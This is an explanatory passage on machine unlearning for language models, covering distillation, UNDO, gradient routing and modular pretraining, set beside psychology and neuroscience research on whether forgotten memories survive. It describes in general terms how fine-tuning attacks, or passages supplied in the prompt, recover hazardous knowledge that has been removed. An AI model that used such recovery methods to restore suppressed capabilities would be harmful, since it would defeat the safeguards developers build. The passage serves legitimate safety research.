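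The never-taught model is not available in practice, so they used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. The student networks again relearned much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. But the quality of the teacher limits the student. In arithmetic, a teacher made with RMU kept 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8 percent on the forgotten operations, compared with 80 and 1.3 percent for the best method. The RMU teacher's student was also less robust. Similarly, a teacher that still reveals Oslo in some contexts could pass it on to its student.

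Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, mixes the unlearned weights with random noise $N$:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_u+\alpha\beta N.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much of the old network to discard and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. The damaged network then learns to imitate the unlearned model. More damage gave more resistance to relearning but took longer to repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 percent of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data.

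The results were weaker on a real pretrained model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters. UNDO made WMDP knowledge harder to relearn, but the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.88 percent on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The repair used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original training, which the researchers think was too little.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

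Filtering and distillation both try to keep unwanted knowledge out of the final network. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets the network learn that knowledge, but in a part of the network the developer can later delete. It is meant for cases where labels are unreliable. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that a filter from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 percent of hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous.

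Their version reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved weights. Text labelled as safe runs with those weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text trains the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method tolerates missed labels because unlabelled text on the unwanted subject also mostly changes the reserved weights, once those have begun to specialise. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a model of 64 million weights trained on English and Spanish stories. When 144 million Spanish tokens went unlabelled, the model kept as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, 0.7 percent as many. If a filter had missed the same tokens, the model would have learned from all 144 million. The leak was smaller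 in larger models, although even the largest model tested was tiny.

They also removed biology from a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it until it predicted biology articles as well as an unfiltered model did. This took 92 million biology tokens, the same number as for a strictly filtered model. A model unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million. The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens, so restoring the subject took roughly two thirds as much text as teaching it initially. A change of style may have affected the PubMed result, but it cannot explain this one, because the fine-tuning text was of the same kind as the training text. The method slowed training on general knowledge by 5 to 6 percent.

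In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a separate module for each restricted subject and choose which modules to switch on for each user. One of their models had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Offering the same options by filtering the training data would require five models, one without any of the four subjects and four that each include one, so a single modular run takes about a fifth as much compute. In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, switching a module off gave results close to filtering.

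The separation is deliberately incomplete. In the four-subject model, half of the batches on a restricted subject also updated the shared weights, because this improved performance when the module was on. The fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues expect larger attacks to recover some of the knowledge, as with filtered models.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports the largest experiments with gradient routing so far, on models of 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers confined unwanted behaviours to adapters on a frozen pretrained model, so deleting the adapters leaves everything the model learned in pretraining.

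### What remains after removal

| Method | Must match a retrained model | Must not produce the answer | Must make the answer unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SISA, replay | Passes if the reference uses the same procedure | Fails if the remaining data reveal the answer | Fails if the remaining data reveal the answer |
| Filtering | Passes for the text removed | Passes if the filter caught enough | Passes within the tested budget, on questions about facts |
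| Filtering with suppression | Fails: pushes predictions below the never-taught level | Passes if suppression carries over to the question | Passes if compared with a filtered model |
| Distillation | Fails: copies the teacher's errors | Passes if the teacher does | Close to a filtered model in small experiments |
| Removable parameters | Approximate: some knowledge leaks into the other weights | Close to filtering | Close to filtering within the tested budget |

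None of these methods removes what a model can work out from the remaining data. In one test, Roland and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories covering 48 themes. A filtered model, trained without the stories about deadlines, still predicted those stories as well as the full model had after 65 percent of its training. For the modular model, the figure was 61 percent. The models had learned most of what they needed to predict these stories from the other themes. A model can infer little about an invented birth city from other data, but it may be able to recover much of a general scientific skill.

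A user can also put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well even though they lacked the knowledge themselves. Their answers came from the passages, so this does not mean the filter had failed to erase that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can find such a passage gains little from having a model read it. A provider could use the effect deliberately by giving everyone the filtered model but only trusted users access to a restricted database.

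If a model must not help even when given a passage to work from, the developer has to add suppression. Circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the passages, but no combination of defences worked when attackers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

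## What happens when people try to forget

Psychologists have an older version of this dispute. When someone cannot recall something, the memory may be gone, or the person may only have lost access to it. A memory is available if the brain still stores it, and accessible if the person can retrieve it with the cues at hand. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, tested this distinction with 929 high-school pupils around Toronto.

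### Stored but out of reach

The pupils heard a list of 12, 24 or 48 words, arranged by category. The name of each category came just before its words, as in "weapons: bomb, cannon", and the pupils knew they had to remember only the words. Half of each class then wrote down the words they remembered on blank numbered lines, while the other half did so on a sheet that listed the category names. Both halves had heard the same list in the same way, so on average they must have stored the same amount, and any difference in recall had to come from retrieval.

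The category names helped most on the list of 48 words from 48 categories, where pupils recalled about 35 words with the names and about 16 without them. When the pupils who had started with blank sheets then received the names, they remembered more words on eight of the nine lists. Pupils who had the names both times did no better on the second test, so the gain probably didn't come from trying again.

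Category names also make it easier to guess. On one 24-word list, pupils with the names wrote down 3.1 more words than pupils without them, and 1.7 of these were correct. Tulving and Pearlstone calculated that guessing would account for only 0.16 of a word, based on data on how often people think of each word when they hear its category.

The category names mainly helped pupils recall words from categories they had missed entirely. On lists with two or four words per category, pupils who remembered any word from a category recalled 2.32 of its words on average, with or without the names.

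Even with the names, pupils missed about a quarter of the words on the hardest list. A better cue might have brought those back too, or the memories might have been lost. A failed cue can't show which, although a cue that works does prove that the memory was available. Tulving and Pearlstone accepted that some memories may decay or be overwritten, but argued that nobody can work out what a person has stored from what the person recalls.

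### Being told to forget

In directed forgetting experiments, people learn something, hear that they can forget it, and later take a test on it anyway. In the item method, an instruction to remember or forget follows each word. In the list method, people study a list of perhaps 10 to 20 words before getting the instruction, then study a second list that they have to remember. Anderson and Hanslmayr (2014) review the results of both methods in *Neural mechanisms of motivated forgetting*.

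| | Item method | List method |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Worse for words to forget | Worse for the first list, better for the second |
| Recognition | Also worse for words to forget | Often impaired only for where a word came from |

The traditional explanation of the item method is selective rehearsal. People hold each word in mind until the instruction arrives, then rehearse the words they need and drop the others. On this account, they never stored the dropped words well. The recognition results fit this explanation, because people should still recognise a word they had stored but could not retrieve.

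Anderson and Hanslmayr object that dropping a word should take no effort, but in several experiments people responded more slowly to a second task after an instruction to forget than after an instruction to remember. In brain scans, more activity in the right prefrontal cortex during attempts to forget was associated with less activity in the left hippocampus, a structure that helps form new memories. They infer that people actively stop a word from being stored. The slower responses show that trying to forget takes effort, but they don't show that the effort goes into inhibition.

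Tan (2024), in *Intentional Forgetting*, argues against both explanations. If rehearsal caused the effect, more time after the instruction should improve memory for the words people were told to remember, but not for the words they were told to forget. Tan gave people 1, 5 or 10 seconds. Extra time made no difference to recognition of either kind of word when the three durations came in random order, but it improved recognition of both kinds when people could predict the duration.

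Tan proposes instead that people quickly retrieve a word once they learn that they will need it, and that this brief retrieval strengthens the memory. To test this, Tan got people to retrieve words they had just been told they could forget. Showing such a word again did not by itself remove the disadvantage, but the disadvantage disappeared when people noticed the repetition or when the word appeared in a recognition test right after the instruction. The result for noticed repetitions is weaker evidence, since people are more likely to notice the repetition of a word they already remember well. The recognition test avoids this problem because the experimenter chose the words.

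All three explanations of the item method concern how well people store a word in the first few seconds. The method therefore reveals little about whether people can get rid of a memory they already have.

The list method is more relevant because people study the whole first list before they are told they can forget it. The psychologist Robert Bjork proposed that the instruction inhibits retrieval of that list without removing the memories. This would explain why people often still recognise the words. It could also explain why they recall the second list better, since fewer old words would get in the way.

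The context-change account explains the same results without inhibition. People told they can forget a list start thinking about something else, which changes their state of mind. At the test, their state of mind is closer to the one they were in when they learned the second list than when they learned the first. Because state of mind acts as a cue, the first list is harder to recall. Rehearsal may also contribute, since people who still need the first list can keep practising it while they study the second.

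Anderson and Hanslmayr favour an active process. In one experiment, magnetic stimulation of the left prefrontal cortex during the forget instruction made people forget more of the first list but did not change their recall of the second. Forgetting also affects every part of the first list, while the benefit to the second list is mainly in its first few words. These findings make it less likely that the forgetting and the benefit have a single cause. But Anderson and Hanslmayr concede that the same brain region is active when people switch tasks, so the stimulation may have helped people stop rehearsing. On both Bjork's account and the context-change account, the words of the first list remain available.

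### Stopping a memory when a reminder appears

The Think/No-Think task, which Anderson and Green introduced in 2001, comes closer to what people do with an unwelcome memory. Participants learn something well and then repeatedly try to keep it out of mind while looking at a reminder of it. If they later recall it less well than similar material they neither practised nor suppressed, psychologists call the difference suppression-induced forgetting. Liu, Hulbert and colleagues ran the task with 497 students in China for *Task compliance predicts suppression-induced forgetting in a large sample* (2021).

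In the learning phase, students studied 66 pairs of loosely related words. In a typical pair for this task, "ordeal" is the cue and "roach" is the target. The students then saw each cue, tried to say its target, and saw the right answer. They repeated this up to three times, until they knew at least half of the pairs. In a final round without feedback, the researchers recorded which pairs each student had learned.

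In the next phase, students saw only the cues, each for three seconds. If the cue was green, they had to recall the target and keep it in mind. If it was red, they had to look at the cue and block out the target without thinking of something else instead. There were 16 green and 16 red cues, and each appeared 12 times. Another 16 pairs served as the baseline, and their cues did not appear in this phase.

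In the last phase, students tried to recall all the targets, whatever the earlier instruction. One test used the original cues, such as "ordeal". The other used independent cues, which the students had not studied, such as "insect" for "roach". The table gives the share of targets recalled, counting only pairs the student had learned.

| Pairs | Original cue | Independent cue |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 54% |
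| Suppressed | 80% | 46% |
| Practised | 93% | 46% |

### Inhibition or interference

A test that uses only the original cue can't show why suppressed words are harder to recall. Someone who sees "ordeal" in red may think of an exam instead, and later "ordeal" brings the exam to mind before the roach. Or the link from "ordeal" to "roach" may have weakened. In both cases the memory of having studied "roach" is unharmed but harder to recall from "ordeal". The inhibition account holds that suppression acts on the target memory itself, which should make it harder to recall from any cue.

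The independent cue is meant to separate these explanations. Thoughts about exams should not interfere when the cue is "insect", so a loss on this test suggests that the memory of "roach" has weakened. Liu, Hulbert and colleagues found a loss of 8 points with the independent cue and 10 points with the original one, and they interpret this as support for inhibition.

Their own table weakens the argument, because words that students had deliberately practised did just as badly with the independent cue as words they had suppressed. Liu, Hulbert and colleagues suggest that practice tied each target more closely to its original cue and so made other cues less effective. But students also saw the cues of suppressed words 12 times, and those targets may sometimes have come to mind despite the students' efforts. Part of the loss for suppressed words could therefore have the same cause. This cannot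 be the full explanation, because the two kinds of word differed by 13 points with the original cue. Another problem is that a student who sees "insect" may think back to "ordeal" in search of the answer, and a weak link from "ordeal" would then affect recall even with the independent cue.

Some experimenters ask people to suppress a memory by blocking it directly, as in this study, and others ask them to think of a substitute. Nardo and Anderson (2024), in *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task*, report that both methods lead to similar amounts of forgetting but different brain activity. Direct suppression is associated with more activity in the right prefrontal cortex and less in the hippocampus. With substitution, activity in the hippocampus stays level or rises.

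*Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression* (Clark, Todorovic and colleagues, 2025) combined 500 measurements from 120 studies. People told to substitute another thought forgot more than people given other instructions when tested with the original cue, but less when tested with an independent cue. Interference would produce this pattern, because the substitute competes with the target only when the original cue appears. Direct suppression causes forgetting even when people are tested with an independent cue. This needs another explanation, and inhibition is a reasonable candidate.

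Nardo and Anderson also describe an "amnesic shadow", in which people forget unrelated events that happened shortly before or after they suppressed a memory. This suggests that suppression disturbs the hippocampus generally, not only the unwanted memory. The review *Tracing memory suppression and transformation* cautions that the brain findings support inhibition but do not establish a single cause for every case of suppression-induced forgetting.

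### How large the effect is

Nardo and Anderson put the typical effect at 7 to 10 percentage points. In Clark and colleagues' larger collection, the average is about 6 points with the original cue and 5 to 6 with an independent one. People therefore still recall most of what they tried to suppress when they see the original cue.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, usually express the effect on a standard scale. One version divides the average loss by how much the loss varies between people:

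$$d=\frac{\text{mean of (baseline recall} - \text{suppressed recall)}}{\text{standard deviation of that difference}}.$$

Psychologists conventionally call an effect size of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. *Memory suppression and its deficiency in psychological disorders* (Stramaccia, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) found an average effect size of 0.28 in healthy people, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.43. Clark and colleagues' estimates range from about 0.20 to 0.40.

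Results varied widely between studies in both meta-analyses. Stramaccia and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new study of healthy people could lie between −0.38 and 0.95, where a negative value means people remember suppressed material better. More suppression attempts were associated with more forgetting on Clark and colleagues' original-cue tests, and effects were larger for personal memories or worries than for words or pictures.

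Stramaccia and colleagues had set out to compare healthy people with people who have psychological disorders or high scores on related traits.

| Group | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.28 | 0.14 to 0.43 |
| Depression and related traits | 0.05 | −0.19 to 0.29 |
| Anxiety and related traits | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.02 |
| Habit of repressing unpleasant feelings | 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.52 |

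The depressed group showed no reliable forgetting, and the anxious group remembered suppressed material slightly better than the baseline. The anxiety result comes from only 90 people in five studies. The pattern fits the inhibition account, because people with poor mental control should forget less if forgetting depends on that control. The same pattern would also appear if anxious or depressed people tired sooner or found the instructions harder to follow.

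### The replication record

Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues reported three early experiments in *Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm*. People suppressed words up to 16 times, but none of the experiments reproduced the forgetting that Anderson and Green had found. By 2024, Nardo and Anderson had counted more than a hundred published studies, most of them positive, and about a dozen failed replications.

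That success rate is higher than the average effect would predict. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size $d$ in a study where everyone suppresses some words and not others, an experimenter needs roughly

$$n\approx\left(\frac{2.8}{d}\right)^2$$

people, which is 100 for an effect of 0.28. The 25 studies in Stramaccia and colleagues' analysis had about 27 healthy participants each on average. A study of that size would detect an effect of 0.28 only about three times in ten. Either many failures remain unpublished, or the effect is considerably larger when experimenters run the task well. There is some support for both. Stramaccia and colleagues warn that publication bias may have inflated their estimate for healthy people, though a formal test did not confirm such a bias. They also found larger effects when the instructions told people exactly how to suppress.

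Small samples cannot explain every failure. Wiechert and colleagues (2023), in *Suppression-induced forgetting*, registered their plan in advance and tested 150 people online, enough to detect an effect of average size more than 90% of the time. They found no forgetting with either kind of cue. According to Nardo and Anderson, the same researchers later found the effect in a laboratory using the same procedure, which suggests that online participants try less hard. But other online studies have found the effect, so the reason for this failure is still unclear.

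*Memory Suppression Does Not Slow Down, but Retrieval Practice Speeds Up Later Recall* (Wolsink, Jacob and Merz, 2026) examines whether the usual score, which counts a word only as recalled or forgotten, is too crude. The researchers tested 80 people in a laboratory and also timed their answers. The usual score showed a small, statistically significant loss, but a Bayesian analysis, which weighs the evidence for an effect against the evidence for none, did not support it. People recalled suppressed words as fast as baseline words. The study had only ten suppressed pairs per person, and unlike Liu, Hulbert and colleagues, Wolsink and colleagues did not use questionnaires during the task to check that people were following the instructions.

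Such checks matter because participants may cheat. Someone who suspects a memory test has a reason to look at a red cue and check that they still remember the target. Liu, Hulbert and colleagues asked students afterwards how often they had done this and scored their answers from 0 (never) to 12. Students who scored 3 or less showed forgetting. The 24 who scored 4 did not, and the 15 who scored higher recalled suppressed words better than baseline words when they saw the original cue. Expecting a test was not by itself related to forgetting.

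Non-compliance plausibly explains some failures, but the correlation between checking and forgetting was weak overall. At −0.21, it accounted for about 4 percent of the variation between students. The students also answered these questions after the memory test, so those who had found the suppressed words easy to recall may have been more inclined to say that they had been checking.

A much larger test is under way. *Controlling unwanted memories* (2021) describes a replication at many sites that uses both direct suppression and substitution, and Nardo and Anderson give its size as about 4,000 people in 21 countries. Supporters and sceptics of the effect lead it together. Researchers presented the project at an Association for Psychological Science convention in May 2026. The session summary, *Forgetting By Design* (2026), describes suppression as observable but dependent on context, and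 gives no figures. Nardo and Anderson had already noted that they did not review the final procedure and could not say whether it follows best practice, so a negative result could be disputed.

The popular belief that suppression backfires has weaker support than suppression-induced forgetting. The belief comes largely from experiments in which people try not to think of a white bear for several minutes and afterwards report more thoughts of it than people who never tried. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, points out that in 18 to 46 percent of the cases in two meta-analyses, people who had suppressed a thought later reported fewer thoughts of it, not more. In the newer meta-analysis, the rebound was no longer significant after a correction for bias in small studies.

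### Whether more than access is lost

Niczyporuk reports that people still recalled fewer suppressed words when experimenters paid them for each correct answer, which suggests that they weren't just holding the words back. Showing people the suppressed words and asking whether they have seen them before is a better test of whether the memory itself is weaker, because they don't have to use a cue to recall the word.

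In *Intentional Suppression Can Lead to a Reduction of Memory Strength*, Waldhauser, Lindgren and Johansson (2012) tested recognition in 22 people who had suppressed each of 30 words 18 times. The participants recognised these words significantly less well than baseline words. Clark and colleagues found an average loss of 2 to 4 points on recognition tests, which is smaller than the loss in recall. Interference between a cue and its target does not easily explain the loss in recognition, because the cue is absent from the test. The list method of directed forgetting usually leaves recognition of the words themselves intact, so suppressing individual memories may have a different effect.

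Poorer recognition still does not prove that a memory has been erased. A word may seem less familiar even though much of the memory remains, and recognition can fail for the same reasons as other kinds of retrieval. Psychologists have looked for remaining memory in other ways, such as measuring how quickly people relearn forgotten material.

A memory can also lose detail while the person still recalls the event. In *Direct Suppression as a Mechanism for Controlling Unpleasant Memories in Daily Life* (2014), Küpper, Benoit and colleagues taught 24 people to associate everyday objects with distressing scenes, such as accidents and assaults. Each object resembled something in its scene, much as a harmless object can remind someone of a real trauma. The participants suppressed 16 of the scenes ten times each and later described all the scenes aloud.

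| Measure | Baseline | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes described well enough to identify | 99% | 93% |
| Correct details per scene | 11.1 | 9.8 |
| Scenes with all the essential elements | 59% | 50% |

People gave fewer details even for the scenes they could identify. A score that counts each memory as recalled or forgotten would miss this. Küpper and colleagues conclude that suppression can partly disrupt a memory that people can still reach. But their test does not establish that the missing details were gone, because people described the scenes freely. A question about a particular detail might have brought it back, as the category names did for Tulving and Pearlstone's pupils.

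There is little evidence on how long the forgetting lasts. Nardo and Anderson describe a study in which people suppressed memories from their own lives. The effect was present on the same day but not a few months or a year later. By then, the benefit of deliberately practising other memories had also disappeared. The suppressed memories may have recovered, or the memories people had neither suppressed nor practised may have faded to the same level.

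## Whether forgotten memories survive in the brain

When Tulving and Pearlstone gave their pupils category names as cues, the pupils recalled many of the missing words, but not all. When no cue works, the brain may have lost the memory's physical trace, or the trace may survive but be inaccessible. *Forgetting, Reminding, and Remembering* (2004) quotes a classic discussion of amnesia that set out both accounts and concluded, "We are not in a position to decide between these two hypotheses."

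### Why behaviour has not settled it

People can also remember missed words without a new cue. *Spontaneous remembering after recall failure* (1974) reports experiments in which people tried several times to recall lists of 20 words, and did not see a word again once they had recalled it. Most of the words they recalled once and then missed came back on a later attempt, so those words were still in memory. The experiments do not show what happened to the words that never came back, or what happens to memories over years.

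Proving that a memory has gone is much harder. In *Forgetting* (2007), a set of short essays by Davis, Loftus and colleagues, Michael Davis argues that researchers would have to examine a very simple nervous system and show that every cellular and molecular change made by learning had reversed. If any change remained, a sufficiently clever test might bring the memory back. Davis accepts that a memory is gone when all the cells that stored it have died, as in advanced dementia, but thinks that nobody will ever prove complete erasure in a complex living brain.

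In the same collection, John Wixted defines forgetting without mentioning the trace at all. If $q$ is a cue and $R$ is successful retrieval from long-term memory, forgetting has occurred between times $t_1$ and $t_2$ when

$$P(R_{t_1}\mid q) > P(R_{t_2}\mid q).$$

This definition suits experimenters because they can measure both sides, but it is neutral about the cause.

Elizabeth Loftus describes a long, unresolved dispute over whether false information impairs the original memory. In the experiments, people see a stop sign in a picture and later read that it was a yield sign. They then choose between a stop sign and a no-parking sign, so the false detail is not an option. If it has impaired the original memory, misled people should choose the stop sign less often than people who were not misled. Some studies found this and others did not. Even a clear difference would not have shown whether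 the false detail had altered the stored memory or only made it harder to retrieve.

### Savings

Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published the first systematic experiments on memory in 1885, measured what remained by learning the same material twice. If the first learning takes $L_1$ attempts and the second takes $L_2$, then

$$\text{savings} = \frac{L_1 - L_2}{L_1}.$$

Crump Lab's *Memory I*, a textbook chapter, gives figures from a modern replication with rows of 13 nonsense syllables. Learning a row took an average of 30.77 attempts. After 20 minutes, the learner could no longer recite the row perfectly, but relearning it took an average of 16.26 attempts, a saving of 47 percent.

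Someone might relearn a list faster just because practice has made them better at learning lists, and relearning tests on AI models need controls for similar reasons. In 1971, the psychologist Thomas Nelson devised a control for this practice effect. People learned pairs of numbers and nouns, and returned weeks later for a test. Nelson then had them relearn the pairs they had missed, but he kept only some of these intact and shuffled the rest into new pairs. All the numbers and nouns were equally familiar, so any advantage for the intact pairs had to come from memory of the link between them. In 1978, Nelson found savings (an advantage in relearning) even for pairs that people had neither recalled nor recognised.

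Groninger and Groninger (1980), in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*, saw a possible bias in that result. Nelson's participants had learned the pairs by recalling them, and people do better on the kind of test they have prepared for, so recognition could have looked less sensitive than it is. Groninger and Groninger therefore had 35 students learn 20 pairs by recognition, and tested them two, three or four weeks later. The students recalled fewer than 20 percent of the pairs. For the pairs they neither recalled nor recognised, the table gives the percentage correct after they had studied each pair once more.

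| Test after one more study trial | Original pairs | Shuffled pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall within 8 seconds | 38.3 | 25.3 | 13.0 |
| Recall without a time limit | 38.3 | 31.3 | 7.0 |
| Recognition | 46.0 | 33.7 | 12.3 |

A faint memory of an old pair could also have widened the gap by hindering the learning of a new pair with the same number, though this too would require a surviving trace. A better objection is that the recognition test was hard. Students had to match all 20 numbers with all 20 nouns, and an easier test might have detected some of the "unrecognised" pairs.

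The result also does not imply that every forgotten pair left a trace. If some pairs left enough of a trace to guarantee recall after a single study trial, and the others behaved like new pairs, then only $(38.3-25.3)/(100-25.3)$, or about 17 percent, of the forgotten pairs would need to have left a trace to explain the first row of the table.

### Tagging the cells of a memory

Neuroscientists have looked for surviving traces of forgotten memories in the brain. They call the lasting physical trace of a memory an engram, and study it through the neurons that were active during learning. *How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode the Memory* describes the usual way of tagging these neurons. Neurons switch on a gene called *c-fos* when they have been very active, and researchers use mice in which activating this gene also triggers production of a light-sensitive channel. Doxycycline,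 a drug added to the mice's food, prevents the channel from being produced. The researchers withdraw the drug before training and restore it afterwards, so that mainly the neurons active in that period acquire the channel. Blue light delivered into the brain can then make those neurons fire.

Most of these experiments use fear. A mouse that receives foot shocks in a particular chamber later freezes when returned there. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* describes the first test. Researchers tagged neurons while mice received shocks in one chamber, then moved the mice to another chamber they did not fear. The mice froze when light activated the tagged neurons. Mice whose neurons were tagged in the first chamber without shocks did not freeze, so the light alone does not cause freezing.

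In *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, Colón, Famuyide and Eisch (2026) count active neurons as an engram only if silencing them impairs the memory and activating them triggers it.

### Recovery after induced amnesia

Colón and colleagues list several experiments in which light brought back a memory that a mouse seemed to have lost. In the best known, researchers gave mice fear training and immediately injected them with anisomycin, a drug that blocks the production of new proteins and normally prevents a memory from lasting. A day later, these mice froze much less in the training chamber than mice given salt water. On the second day, the researchers put both groups in a different chamber and lit the tagged cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, for three minutes at a time. Both groups froze equally. On the third day, the drugged mice again showed little fear in the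 training chamber, so the light had brought out the memory without restoring the mice's own access to it.

Learning normally gives engram cells stronger synapses and more dendritic spines, the tiny projections on which neurons receive signals. Guskjolen and Cembrowski (2023) note in *Engram neurons* that the drug abolished both changes, but the tagged cells kept their preferential connections to tagged cells in the next region of the hippocampus. The experimenters therefore proposed that the pattern of connections stores a memory and that stronger synapses let ordinary cues retrieve it.

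Very young animals can forget without being given a drug. Guskjolen et al. (2018), in *Recovery of "Lost" Infant Memories in Mice*, trained mice at 17 days of age (infants) or 60 days (adults) and tested them 1, 15, 30 or 90 days later. Freezing fell to almost nothing in the mice trained as infants but not in those trained as adults. Stimulation with light recovered the infant memories up to three months after training. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* reports a similar recovery at 63 days of age, with no effect in mice that had never received shocks.

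### Ordinary forgetting in mice and flies

Neither amnesia nor infancy is the usual reason why adults forget. O'Leary, Bruckner and colleagues (2024), in *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression*, studied how healthy adult mice forget objects. Mice prefer to explore things they have not seen before. After letting mice explore a pair of objects, the researchers replaced one with a new object and calculated

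$$\frac{\text{time with new object} - \text{time with old object}}{\text{total time with both}}.$$

A score near zero means the mouse treats both objects alike. Mice preferred the new object after 24 hours but not after two weeks. The table compares groups of mice, and its middle column gives the midpoint of the confidence interval.

| Comparison | Difference in score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
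| Two weeks after learning, against one day | −0.40 | −0.59 to −0.20 |
| One day after: tagged cells silenced, against no light | −0.25 | −0.49 to −0.01 |
| Two weeks after: tagged cells activated, against no light | +0.17 | 0.00 to 0.34 |
| After forgetting: brief reminder, against no reminder | +0.37 | 0.19 to 0.54 |

In the third comparison, the researchers lit the tagged cells of eight mice for three minutes just before the test but not during it, and gave eleven other mice no light. The effect was only just significant and roughly half the size of the loss. Because the comparison mice received no light, stimulating a different set of cells might have helped just as much. But a mouse can't prefer the new object unless it can tell it from the old one, so if the effect is real, some of the memory had survived.

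The reminded mice spent five minutes with the original objects an hour before the test. O'Leary and colleagues confirmed that five minutes was too short to teach the objects to mice that had never seen them. This test follows Ebbinghaus's reasoning. The evidence from the reminder is stronger than the evidence from the light, although only five mice received the reminder.

O'Leary and colleagues describe forgetting as learning that an object no longer matters. In their model, the strength $V$ of the association between object and place changes at each step by

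$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(o - V),$$

where $o$ is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.07 for absences, so ten absences in a row would reduce the strength to 48 percent. The model reproduces the mice's forgetting curve. It cannot decide between the two accounts, however, because $V$ would fall in the same way whether the trace was fading or becoming harder to reach. O'Leary and colleagues assume the latter.

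*Forgotten memory storage and retrieval in Drosophila* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that a forgotten memory can survive in fruit flies for at least eight days. The researchers trained flies once to associate a smell with a 90-volt shock. Two days later, the flies no longer avoided the smell. One round of retraining at 30 volts brought the avoidance back after two, six or eight days, but not after 20. The same retraining taught untrained flies little or nothing, and it had no effect if the researchers switched the smells. After 20 days, the memory may have been gone or too weak for this retraining to revive.

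### Objections to the engram interpretation

Gisquet-Verrier (2022), in *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?*, agrees that the amnesic mice kept their memories but disputes the explanation. On this account, a drug like anisomycin puts the animal in an unusual internal state, which becomes part of what it learns. The animal later fails the test because it has returned to its normal state. The best evidence is that a second dose just before the test can bring the memory back. *Rehebbilitating Memory* (2016) reports this effect for injections into the brain and elsewhere in the body. If blocking protein production had cut off access to the memory, blocking it again should not restore access.

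Gisquet-Verrier also questions whether synapses store memories, since seizures also strengthen synapses. By analogy, exercise enlarges a muscle, and stimulating the muscle can reproduce a movement, but the muscle does not store the movement. However, Gisquet-Verrier overstates the case by saying the recovered memory formed without any synaptic change. The drug prevented synapses from strengthening but left the preferential connections between tagged cells in place.

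Freezing is also a crude measure, because it shows that an animal is afraid but not what it remembers. A further test on mice partly addresses this problem. The researchers tagged the cells that encoded a harmless chamber, gave the mice anisomycin to cause amnesia, and later activated those cells with light while shocking the mice elsewhere. The mice then froze in the harmless chamber but not in an unrelated one, so the tagged cells still represented that place.

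The tag also supplies information, because it records which cells were active during learning and would preserve that record even if the brain had lost every means of activating those cells together. Successful reactivation is therefore good evidence that the connections leading from the cells to a response have survived, but weaker evidence that the whole memory is intact. Guskjolen and Cembrowski likewise warn that the engram remains in many ways a hypothetical construct.

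### Decay and active removal

The brain does change physically as animals forget. O'Leary and colleagues found fewer and smaller spines on the tagged cells after two weeks than after one day. Mice given a drug that inhibits Rac1, a signalling protein, still remembered the objects after two weeks, while mice given a drug that activates Rac1 forgot sooner. Forgetting in these mice therefore depends on a biological process that drugs can speed up or slow down, not just on time.

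New neurons may also disrupt old memories. The dentate gyrus keeps adding neurons throughout life, which form connections in circuits that already store memories. Akers, Martinez-Canabal and colleagues (2014), in *Hippocampal Neurogenesis Regulates Forgetting During Adulthood and Infancy*, found that increasing the supply of new neurons after learning was enough to make adult mice forget. O'Leary and colleagues, however, found that mice housed with toys grew more new neurons but remembered the objects for longer, perhaps because the toys acted as reminders.

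These findings could be consistent with the recovery experiments. A cell that loses spines becomes harder for cues to activate, so partial loss of the trace may cause the loss of access. New neurons may also blur a memory instead of removing it. Colón and colleagues list some experiments that link new neurons to a shift from precise memories to vaguer ones, which make animals respond to similar places as if they were the same.

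### Attempts to erase fear

Some researchers have tried to destroy a memory on purpose. The usual treatment for fear is extinction, in which an animal that learned to fear a tone paired with a shock hears the tone repeatedly without the shock. *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fear often returns with time, after re-exposure to what caused it, or in the place where the animal learned it. Extinction therefore seems to add a second memory that suppresses the first.

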